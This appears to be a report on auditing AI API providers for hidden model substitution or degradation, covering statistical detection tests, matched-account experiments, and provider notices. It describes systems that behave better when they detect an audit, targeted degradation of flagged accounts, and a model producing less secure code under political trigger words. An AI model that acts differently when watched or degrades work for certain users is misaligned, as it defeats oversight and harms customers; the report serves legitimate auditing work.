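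The auditor uses a genuine copy of the model to generate 100 local answers to each question, then scores how unusual each of these answers and the API's answer are. To score an answer, the auditor finds each token's rank among the genuine model's possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. The API answer's percentile is the fraction of local answers with lower scores, so if it scores higher than 37 of the 100, its percentile is 0.37.

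If the API serves the genuine model, every percentile is equally likely, so over many questions they should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that picks unlikely tokens more often will have too many high ones. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. For n percentiles sorted from lowest to highest, with rᵢ the i-th of them, it is:

ω² = 1 ÷ (12n) + the sum of ((2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − rᵢ)²

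With four questions, percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost perfectly even and give a test statistic of about 0.02. Percentiles of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, which is not quite significant at the 5% level with so few questions. Zhu and colleagues used 100 questions.

They simulated providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of the answers, and averaged the test's power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the averages were 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59. The MMD test, with the same number of API calls, averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. Both tests were nearly useless against 8-bit versions of two of the models. Hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. But those instructions were crude. A sentence asking for only general advice on one subject, the kind of prompt modification that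 Anthropic listed for Fable 5, would leave the answers to most ordinary questions unaffected.

Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for questions likely to produce telltale ranks. The method also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude, GPT or Gemini. *API-TAIL* (2026) likewise sends ordinary prompts once each and needs the claimed model, but it scores the API's answers directly, so the auditor doesn't have to generate thousands of local answers for comparison.

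### One token and its log probabilities

In the cheapest test, Chauvin and colleagues send the model the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates for that token. Each reply provides up to 20 precise numbers instead of one word. They send the request ten times to establish a reference and ten times later for comparison.

For each candidate token, the auditor averages its log probability in each batch. If a candidate is missing from a reply, it gets the lowest log probability in that reply. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two averages, averaged across candidates. Suppose three candidates had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first batch and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so the statistic is 0.14. Shuffling the replies between the batches, as in the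 MMD test, shows how often chance would produce a value that high. The prompt can be trivial because most updates alter weights throughout the model, which slightly changes its response to every prompt.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It makes 58 altered copies of an open model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise. The alterations are graded from barely any change to severe damage, so the benchmark can measure how small a change each method detects. The team applied it to five models with at most 8 billion weights.

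The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and the MMD test 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year for log probabilities, $332 for algebra and $146 for MMD. The claim that log probability tracking is 1,000 times cheaper comes from the comparison with MMD. Log probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because their margins of error overlap.

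The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, or the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The MMD test was equally reliable only when half the weights had been deleted. All the methods had difficulty detecting low-rank fine-tuning, the common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which one step changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Low-rank fine-tuning strong enough to weaken answers would change the weights far more than one step does. But if the provider used the weakened model only for flagged requests, a test that sends "x" would miss it.

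Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Without confirmation, nobody can tell how many of the 37 changes came from new weights and how many from new chips or software.

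### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Most services don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, 23% did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, B3IT, that needs only the returned text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

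A low temperature makes such prompts extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, because the system divides each token's score by the temperature before it calculates probabilities. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and confirming the difference would take hundreds of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. If one token already scored well above the other, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature.

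The auditor first sends many random one-token prompts, three times each, at temperature 0, and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and varying batch sizes on the server produce enough exact ties for the most likely token, even though such ties ought to be rare. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. In each later check, the auditor sends each of the five prompts three times and reads only the first token of each of the 15 answers.

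The test statistic is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new share of the answers. If a prompt used to get "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, and now gets only "red", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Using several prompts reduces false alarms. An unchanged model will give three matching answers to an evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time, but it will do so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

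On TinyChange, now extended to nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. An improved version of the MMD test reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found them on 73% to 78%, depending on how hard they searched. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excluded most of the strongest closed models. In a separate trial they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. This shows that B3IT works on a live service, but replacing the whole model is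 a far bigger change than the ones TinyChange was designed to measure.

### Writing style and simple choices

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features of style, such as emotional tone, confidence and variety of vocabulary. They had five older OpenAI models each write 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 news-related posts, and scored each text with word-counting software. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so they divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, a difference in any one of them would count only if its p-value were below 0.25%. Alternatively, they combine the p-values of independent features into one.

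The method could tell different language models apart, but the comparison did not include slightly altered copies of the same model. It needs far more text than the other tests, but its results are readable. An auditor can learn, for example, that reviews have become less varied or more cheerful, which helps in choosing what to examine next.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for resellers that uses almost no text. The auditor asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Different models favour different options, even when they are supposed to choose at random. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, usually the developer's official API.

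A chi-squared test on each question compares the observed counts with those expected if both sources had the same preferences. The auditor then combines the five p-values:

T = the average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

This formula lets one informative question outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005. A plain average would be 0.4.

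Miao and colleagues tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of one model posing as another. Even the hardest substitution to detect had an average p-value of about 0.005. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the reference. In simulations, they also estimated the share of requests that went to the substitute, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when half the requests did.

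The test uses the official API as its reference, so it can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. To check a developer, the auditor would have to use earlier answers from the developer's API as the reference. The test would then detect changes over time.

### What the tests need, and what closed models still allow

| Test | Access needed | Reference | Cost | Smallest change detected | Resistance to evasion |
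|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Text | Public weights, or earlier answers | Under $1 per audit | Lower precision or one pass of fine-tuning, not reliably | Low: repeats recognisable prompts, and mixing models defeats it |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text | A local copy of the model | 100 short API requests, plus 10,000 local answers | 4-bit precision | Highest here: ordinary questions sent once, but untested against an informed provider |
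| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | Earlier replies | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning | Low: the provider can recognise the prompt or withhold the numbers |
| B3IT | Text, low temperature, visible first token | Earlier replies | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning | Low: unusual one-token prompts |
| Style features (Dima and colleagues) | Text | Earlier texts | Over 1,000 texts per comparison | A different model | Moderate: ordinary requests, but very many of them |
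| Choice test (Miao and colleagues) | Text | Official API, or earlier answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | A different model in the same family | Low: repeats five fixed questions |

The two most sensitive tests depend on features that leading providers are withdrawing or never offered. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none. Many of OpenAI's newer models don't return them. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.1 still returned some log probabilities, while GPT-5.3's chat model gave an error stating that reasoning models don't support them.

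The temperature setting is disappearing too. GPT-5.4 accepts it only with reasoning turned off. Another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, points out that a request that doesn't specify reasoning can set the temperature on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.5, because their defaults differ. OpenAI's API reference, which now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, warns that support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. An auditor should send each model a trial request before planning a test around either feature.

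Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter's documentation. If a user sets the temperature to 0 for that model, OpenRouter ignores the setting without returning an error. B3IT would then wrongly classify most open-ended prompts as border inputs, because they get more than one answer at an ordinary temperature. Those prompts would lack the sensitivity that makes the method work. Hidden reasoning also prevented Chauvin and colleagues from using B3IT on two endpoints, where the service concealed the first tokens the model produced.

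Providers have a security reason to limit access to log probabilities. Researchers have used them to work out parts of the internal structure of closed models, and several companies restricted related features in response. These restrictions make copying harder but remove the cheapest way to check the service. For the leading closed models, auditors are mostly left with tests that compare ordinary text, generated at the provider's own settings, with earlier answers.

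### Why an unchanged model can fail

A sensitive test also detects changes unrelated to the model's quality. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities vary between types of chip and versions of the serving software, even in controlled conditions. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate these causes from new weights. Less sensitive tests are less affected. When Zhu and colleagues moved three models to a different graphics chip, their rank-based test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, compared with a target of 5%.

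Formatting differences can cause more test failures than hardware differences. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of a Mistral model's answers. The MMD test compares text character by character when it has no access to tokens, so the missing space shifted every later character by one position, and the endpoint failed every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the failure rate fell to 21%.

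Changes to instructions and settings can also make an audit fail. Miao and colleagues kept the same four models and changed only details such as the system prompt or the answer format. With DeepSeek Flash, changes such as a request for JSON output caused at least 99% of audits to fail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes. The served model did change if the provider edited the instructions, but the provider did not cause the result if the auditor's own software edited them.

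A change made by an intermediary can also look like a change in the model. OpenRouter ignored one of its reasoning effort settings for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on. Someone who had been using that setting to request high effort could have seen Claude's answers change that day even though Anthropic had changed nothing.

Some newer tests measure behaviour that harmless changes are less likely to affect. *KBF* (2026) asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the model's most likely answer to each. Changes in deployment alter these answers far less often than they alter sampled text. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several software tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. Adding a system prompt will probably change the model's wording but may not change which tool it picks.

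Frequent testing adds false alarms, as it does with benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues tested hourly, so on live services they dropped the 5% threshold and required a statistic at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence over time, much like the sequential test for benchmarks.

Auditors should try their chosen test on data where they expect no difference. They can collect reference answers in two separate weeks and compare the weeks many times, using different samples. If far more than 5% of these comparisons find a significant difference, the service varies too much from week to week for the standard 5% threshold, and a later difference at that threshold would be very weak evidence that the model has changed.

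### From a change to a loss of quality

The size of a change in distribution is a poor guide to harm. Across pairs of endpoints and reference models, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test. Some pairs gave very different answers but scored almost equally, often because both models failed nearly every task in different ways.

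An auditor who detects that a model's precision has been reduced can't tell from that alone how much its performance has changed. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.17% for the original. If that gap is real, an auditor using new questions each period would need about 250,000 each time to confirm it, and the test has only about 14,000. Few customers would notice the loss. But the same reduction lowered the much smaller Llama 3 8B's score on difficult mathematics from 20.4% to 15.2%.

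If a positive result holds up on fresh answers, and the log shows no cause on the auditor's side or at an intermediary, the next step is to run the fixed benchmark and compare the results with earlier ones. The auditor must have collected those earlier results in advance, because the old version may no longer exist. Adding tasks similar to the customer's own work helps. In their audits, Gao and colleagues found more differences with prompts about coding and general questions than with Wikipedia passages.

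If the distribution test is clearly positive but the benchmark of 470 tasks shows no significant fall, the auditor can report that the served model changed and that a general loss of more than about 5 points on those tasks is unlikely. A loss of 2 points would still be quite possible. It would therefore be wrong to report either that the model was "secretly downgraded" or that the change had "no effect on quality".

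Auditors should also keep running the benchmark when the distribution tests find nothing. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, and first-token tests check only the start of the answer, so these tests would not have detected the lower default effort in Claude Code. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit of reasoning effort that needs no reference model. Until such audits are common, auditors have to rely on the output token counts in their logs and on benchmark tasks that require long reasoning.

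## Finding degradation aimed at particular users or requests

The benchmarks and statistical tests described so far measure the service an auditor receives on questions the auditor chose. They can easily miss degradation that affects only other users or other questions.

A restriction that affects few requests barely changes a model's average score. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of requests. If a safeguard made that share of requests fail, a model that normally succeeds at 60% of tasks would succeed at 59.982%, a drop of 0.018 percentage points. A benchmark that uses different tasks each time would need about 116 million tasks per period to detect that drop. If the auditor instead tests only the kind of request they suspect is affected, and success there falls from 60% to 40%, about 95 tasks in each group are enough.

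An auditor who samples requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including one affected request, and that one failure would look like any other. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out that audits of this kind can prove misconduct only if the auditor observes it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking that a provider runs the model it claims to, assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of queries, more than 300 times the share in Anthropic's estimate. If the provider degrades only certain accounts, an auditor with an unaffected account will find nothing, however many requests they send.

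The auditor therefore has to guess what triggers the degradation, then compare requests that have the trigger with requests that don't.

### How Glasnost tested internet providers

Internet users had the same problem when some providers slowed BitTorrent but not other traffic. Glasnost, a free online test launched in March 2008, let people check their own connections. The user's browser exchanged two streams of data with a test server (Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues, 2010). One contained BitTorrent messages, and the other contained random bytes in packets of the same sizes and order. A large difference in speed suggested that the internet provider was slowing BitTorrent because of its content.

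Other traffic on the line could also slow one of the streams. In one case, two identical streams sent one after the other differed in speed by a factor of three. Glasnost therefore ran each type several times, discarded tests in which runs of the same type varied too much, and compared the fastest run of each. To choose a threshold, the researchers looked at 302 tests on networks that they knew didn't interfere. If they counted any gap above 20% as interference, they wrongly accused the provider in about 0.6% of these tests. With this threshold, however, they missed slowdowns smaller than 20%.

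By September 2009 more than 350,000 people had used Glasnost, and about 10% of tests found interference. People who already suspected their internet provider were probably more likely to try it. Among the 30 providers with the highest rates of interference, the median provider interfered with 21% of the users tested. A test that found no interference for one customer was therefore weak evidence of how the same provider treated others.

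The method could also expose a detector that was too broad. Kabel Deutschland, a German cable company, slowed file-sharing in the evenings. Dischinger and colleagues sent ordinary web and email traffic through the ports that file-sharing programs normally use, and the network slowed that too. The same traffic ran at normal speed on random ports. An auditor could send a model harmless prompts that share one feature with distillation requests, such as a "reasoning" field, and check whether that feature alone makes the answers worse.

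### Four comparisons

| Design | What the auditor compares | What else could cause a difference | What a repeated difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | The same task with and without the suspected trigger | The trigger makes the task harder, or the model learned in training to respond to it differently | The trigger affects the answers, whether or not anyone intended it to |
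| Matched accounts | The same prompts from a new account, an established one and a suspected one | Different settings, regions or service tiers; stricter checks on new accounts; a routing fault that keeps affecting one user | The service differs between accounts |
| Matched platforms | The same model bought from its developer and through cloud companies | Different chips, software, default settings or safeguards | Something other than the weights differs, if both platforms serve the same snapshot |
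| Random assignment | Tasks that a program assigns at random to accounts and times | Too few tasks, or graders who know which account produced an answer | The account or the time made the difference, though not which feature of it |

The results of a matched-prompt audit can be hard to interpret. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes one such audit of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, a description of the customer. It sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests. With no trigger words, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2% when the customer was "an industrial control system based in Tibet".

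Lawfare suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out an especially bad result, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Each version produced 250 programs. If the baseline also consisted of 250 and all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Three or four of 120 descriptions that had no effect would therefore still show such a gap. The two prompts also differ in two ways, since one mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet and the other mentions neither. Comparing all the prompts that mentioned Tibet with otherwise identical prompts without that word would have been more convincing. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the combined rates.

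Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show intent. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so no hidden filter or router could have been responsible. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the effect was an unintended result of political training. An auditor who found the same gap through a provider's API could easily have blamed a hidden safeguard.

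Testing other models as controls can narrow down the cause of a performance gap. To look for the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, for example, an auditor could have written pairs of debugging tasks with the same bug, one in a program that trains a language model across many machines and the other in a program that forecasts the weather. Fable 5 might do worse on the training program only because such code is harder, so the auditor would also have to give both versions to other strong models. Claude Mythos 5 would have been a better control because it has the same weights, provided that this safeguard was among those Anthropic lifted for its vetted partners. Comparing the gaps on two models takes more tasks than measuring the gap on one, and detecting a 20-point difference between them requires about 190 tasks for each of the four combinations of model and version.

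Comparisons between platforms also need ordinary prompts as a control. If a model scores 3 points lower through one cloud company on ordinary prompts and 15 points lower on suspected ones, the auditor has about 12 points left to explain. Miao and colleagues warn that auditors can't tell from the text of the answers whether such a gap comes from a different model, an added tool or another part of the system. Equal scores don't rule out degradation, because Anthropic shares signs of distillation with cloud companies, and both platforms might be treating the customer as a suspect.

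### Three accounts and 300 letters

Suppose the insurer that sorts claim letters in bulk suspects its main account is getting worse answers than other customers' accounts. It picks 300 difficult letters whose correct category its staff agree on and sends them through its main account, a lightly used account in another department, and a new account belonging to an outside consultant. The consultant's account matters because a provider may link accounts within one organisation and treat them alike.

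A program sends the three copies of each letter within a few minutes of one another, in random order, with identical settings and instructions. The insurer also sends 300 unrelated tasks, such as finding dates in contracts, in the same way. The results below are invented.

| Account | Letters sorted correctly, out of 300 | Unrelated tasks done correctly, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | 171 | 211 |
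| Other department | 204 | 214 |
| Consultant | 207 | 209 |

The consultant's account got 58 letters right that the main account got wrong, and the reverse happened with 22. If both accounts received the same service, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The other two accounts had nearly equal scores, so neither the age of an account nor its link to the insurer explains the gap.

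The insurer then looks for innocent causes. The log shows the same model name and input token count for every copy of a letter, so a mistake in the insurer's own software is unlikely. A routing fault could keep sending one customer to a bad server, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. But that would probably have affected the unrelated tasks too, and the main account did those as well as the others. A week later the insurer repeats the test with 300 new letters and finds a similar gap.

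It can now reasonably conclude that the provider's system handles this kind of request differently for this account. It still doesn't know whether a distillation detector is responsible, or whether anyone chose the account deliberately. It sends the provider the results and request IDs and asks whether a safeguard was active. If the provider finds a mistaken flag and removes it, a third test should show the gap closing.

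### When the audit changes the result

The insurer's test could have looked like distillation, because three accounts sent the same 300 prompts at nearly the same times and such coordination is one of the signs providers look for. If the provider flagged all three accounts halfway through, their scores would fall together and the gap would shrink. If one account sent many more requests than the others, the test might get that account flagged and create the difference it was meant to measure. The auditor should send the same number of requests from each account, spread them over several days, and compare the early results with the late ones.

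The opposite problem is that a provider might recognise an audit and give it better service. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

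More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its own checks would screen for such software.

An AI provider could recognise a public benchmark, a repeated prompt, or an account in a known evaluator's name. There appears to be no public evidence that a provider has recognised an audit for hidden degradation in this way. Ferrara's closest example is from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public. Meta didn't need to detect a test,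 because it chose which model to submit.

Ferrara suggests looking for a hidden trigger by keeping the task fixed and changing one kind of cue at a time: the form of the prompt, data attached to the request, the apparent identity of the user, the overall mix of prompts, or signs of monitoring. If the answers change with only one of these cues, that cue is probably the trigger. Nobody has yet validated the procedure, and it would miss any trigger outside these five kinds of cue.

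*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit. If a company knows the auditor's questions and controls the only channel for answers, it can substitute a better-behaved model during the audit, and asking more questions won't reveal the switch. The auditor needs a second channel, such as the interface that ordinary customers use. In a simulated audit of 750 queries, using 127 of them to compare the two channels caught the deception 70% of the time.

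The two channels can differ for legitimate reasons, such as a chatbot app and an API having different system prompts. The auditor has to know how large the normal difference is, and shouldn't rely on the provider's figure, because a dishonest provider could overstate it to hide manipulation.

Records of ordinary work can help show whether a model performs differently outside an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a company that recognises every audit question, and concludes that the auditor needs private knowledge of the likely answers. A customer who has logged results from real work has some of this knowledge. If a model passes 70% of the audit tasks but only 50% of equally difficult real ones, the audit may not be measuring the service that customers receive.

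### Disguised and pooled queries

An audit is hardest to recognise when it consists of work the customer needs done anyway. A software team could randomly assign each incoming repair job to one of two accounts and have staff grade the results without knowing which account produced them. Because each job would go to only one account, the team couldn't compare the accounts on the same job, and it would need about 770 jobs to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%. At 40 jobs a working day, that takes about four weeks. Like the rank-based test from Zhu and colleagues, this design doesn't hide which account sent each request, so a provider that had marked an account as an auditor's could still treat it better.

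Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their network addresses and imitate ordinary users. This advice is risky for an AI audit because distillers also try to avoid being recognised, by spreading their requests and mixing them with unrelated traffic. The disguise helps hide an audit but makes it more likely to be mistaken for distillation.

Glasnost's developers worried that internet providers would favour traffic from the test servers, so they published the server software to let anyone run a new one. They admitted that a determined company could keep track of the servers, but thought few would risk being caught. Publishing software that writes new audit tasks for each customer would make an AI audit harder to recognise, but somebody would have to maintain that software. Glasnost has been unavailable since February 2017 because it relied on Java applets, according to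 MPI-SWS, the research institute that hosted it.

Auditors can also pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for testing whether a model treats two groups of people equally. Each participant sends its own private queries and shares only counts, such as how many people in each group got a favourable decision. No participant has to reveal sensitive records or send a suspicious number of requests. The method assumes the provider can't distinguish the queries from ordinary traffic.

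Participants could lie on the provider's behalf by inventing their counts. In a simulation with 20 honest participants, two dishonest ones could make a clearly biased model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect the counts in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each. Participants give less weight to anyone whose reports are inconsistent from round to round, because a liar has to keep adjusting the numbers to cancel out everyone else's. With this defence, models that were moderately or very unfair never passed as fair, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest.

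A pooled total would be a poor way to detect degradation aimed at particular accounts. If one of 1,000 equally active participants fell from 60% success to 40%, the total would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. Participants would have to share their individual results, as Glasnost's users in effect did. The pool would also have to be large. If a provider had targeted 0.1% of organisations, a random group of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one target. Testing every member of that group at the 5% level would produce about 150 false alarms, so everyone with a positive result would have to repeat the test on new tasks.

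### Terms of service and safe harbours

Auditors can break a provider's rules even when all their questions are harmless. A matched-account audit needs several accounts, and nearly every design needs automated requests, so the auditor has to check whether each service's terms allow both. Opening accounts under false names would be a poor solution, since distillers do the same and the provider could close the accounts before the audit ends.

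*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that AI companies often claimed to support independent research without stating when it would violate their usage policies. Enforcement varied and was often lax at OpenAI. Midjourney, an image-generation company, threatened account suspension or legal action after an artist's tests suggested that its model reproduced copyrighted pictures. This evidence shows that companies can use their terms against critics. However, it is more than two years old and concerns safety and copyright research, so it doesn't show how companies would treat a degradation audit today. A more recent but unconfirmed example is the company that said in November 2026 that Anthropic had accused it of distillation, apparently because of the company's automated tests.

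The paper proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise by AI companies not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith evaluation. Protections at the time covered only security research. They probably would not have covered someone looking for hidden degradation, unless the degradation also created a security flaw.

A safe harbour could weaken this kind of audit if researchers had to register their accounts with the provider, because the provider would then know which accounts to give the better model. Researchers could instead register with an outside body, such as a university, that revealed an account's purpose only if the provider tried to close it. This would protect the researcher's access but not the audit's results, because a provider that mistook the account for a distiller's could weaken the answers it gave that account without closing it.

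## What only the provider can show: notices, outside assessors and verified inference

The insurer with three accounts could show that its main account got worse answers on claim letters, but not why. To find the reason, an investigator would need the provider's records of the rule that the system applied, the flag on the account, the action that followed, the number of other accounts affected, and past changes to the rule.

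If the records contain no rule and no flag, the cause is probably a fault. If a rule against reasoning extraction matched the insurer's prompts by accident, it is a false positive. The change history is the best place to look for a pretext. It might show that the provider broadened the rule on the day its servers ran short of capacity and narrowed it when new ones arrived, or that someone added the makers of rival programming tools to the list of suspects by hand. Neither would be visible in the insurer's scores. Messages between the people who approved the change would reveal their purpose more directly, but few providers would release those without a court order.

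A provider could also rewrite its records after a complaint. To rule this out, it can publish a hash of each day's log when the day ends. An investigator who later receives the log can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has edited the log since. This check doesn't establish that the log was truthful to begin with.

### Notices and appeals

A notice gives the customer part of this evidence immediately. When Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible in June, it told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why", in a statement that Willison reproduced. Fable's notices now name the model that answered, and the API returns a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also dates one change on its help page, an update to the biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and API, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. This staggered rollout alone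 could have caused differences between platforms that month.

But a notice covers only the measures a provider chooses to announce, so a customer who gets none can't conclude that nothing happened. Forethought recommends that providers pledge not to make undisclosed interventions. If a provider had made that pledge, a customer without a notice would know that either nobody had altered the answer or the provider had broken its word. Forethought adds that providers should disclose interventions prominently, so a passage deep in a system card wouldn't be enough. It also suggests publishing a "system spec" that describes how the whole served model behaves, since documents about training don't bind the software around the weights.

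A useful notice also includes instructions for appealing. Appeals correct individual mistakes, but to estimate how many accounts were wrongly flagged, the provider should have someone review a random sample of those it flagged. If 48 out of 400 are innocent, then about 12% of all flagged accounts are innocent, give or take 3 percentage points. Outsiders can't draw this sample because they don't know which accounts the provider has flagged.

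### Whether notices help distillers

Anthropic's point that people can probe a visible safeguard applies to distillation detectors too. Suppose a provider flags any account that sends more than a threshold number of similar prompts a day, and the threshold is between 1 and 10,000. If the provider notifies flagged accounts immediately, a distiller can halve the range with each attempt and find the threshold in 14 attempts.

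If the notice comes 30 days later, 14 attempts in a row take more than a year. But a distiller with thousands of accounts can try a different number on each and learn the threshold after a single month, so a delay works well only if the provider also changes its thresholds. When the measure is altered output, a late notice also reveals which answers the distiller should throw away, although the distiller will still have lost a month and paid for those answers.

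| Form of notice | What an innocent customer can do | What a distiller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with the answer | Rephrase, appeal, or use another model | Whether each attempt triggered the detector |
| Delayed by up to 30 days | Redo the affected work and ask for a refund | The same, but late, and which answers to discard |
| Published totals only | Nothing about their own account | Almost nothing |

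Providers should notify customers of refusals and fallbacks immediately, since a refusal is obvious anyway and a distiller can often recognise a weaker model. Delaying notice is easier to defend for altered output, if the provider sets a maximum delay in advance and refunds innocent customers. Even then, the insurer might have used a month of bad answers to sort real claims, and a refund wouldn't correct those decisions. Every provider could also publish totals at very little risk, though they wouldn't replace telling the people affected.

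American police can face a similar problem when they search a suspect's home. A judge can let them delay telling the suspect about the search, normally for up to 30 days, and they have to ask again if they want longer. No judge reviews an AI provider's decision to delay a notice, but an outside assessor could fill that role.

### What outside assessors may examine

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders inspect some of their work, although for other purposes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally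 privileged material and details of a model's architecture. According to Anthropic, METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, in November, shows how much redactions can matter. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on the report for eleven weeks, and METR took no payment. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a distillation case, the prompts and payment records behind a flag would be customer data, so the public would probably see only conclusions and totals.

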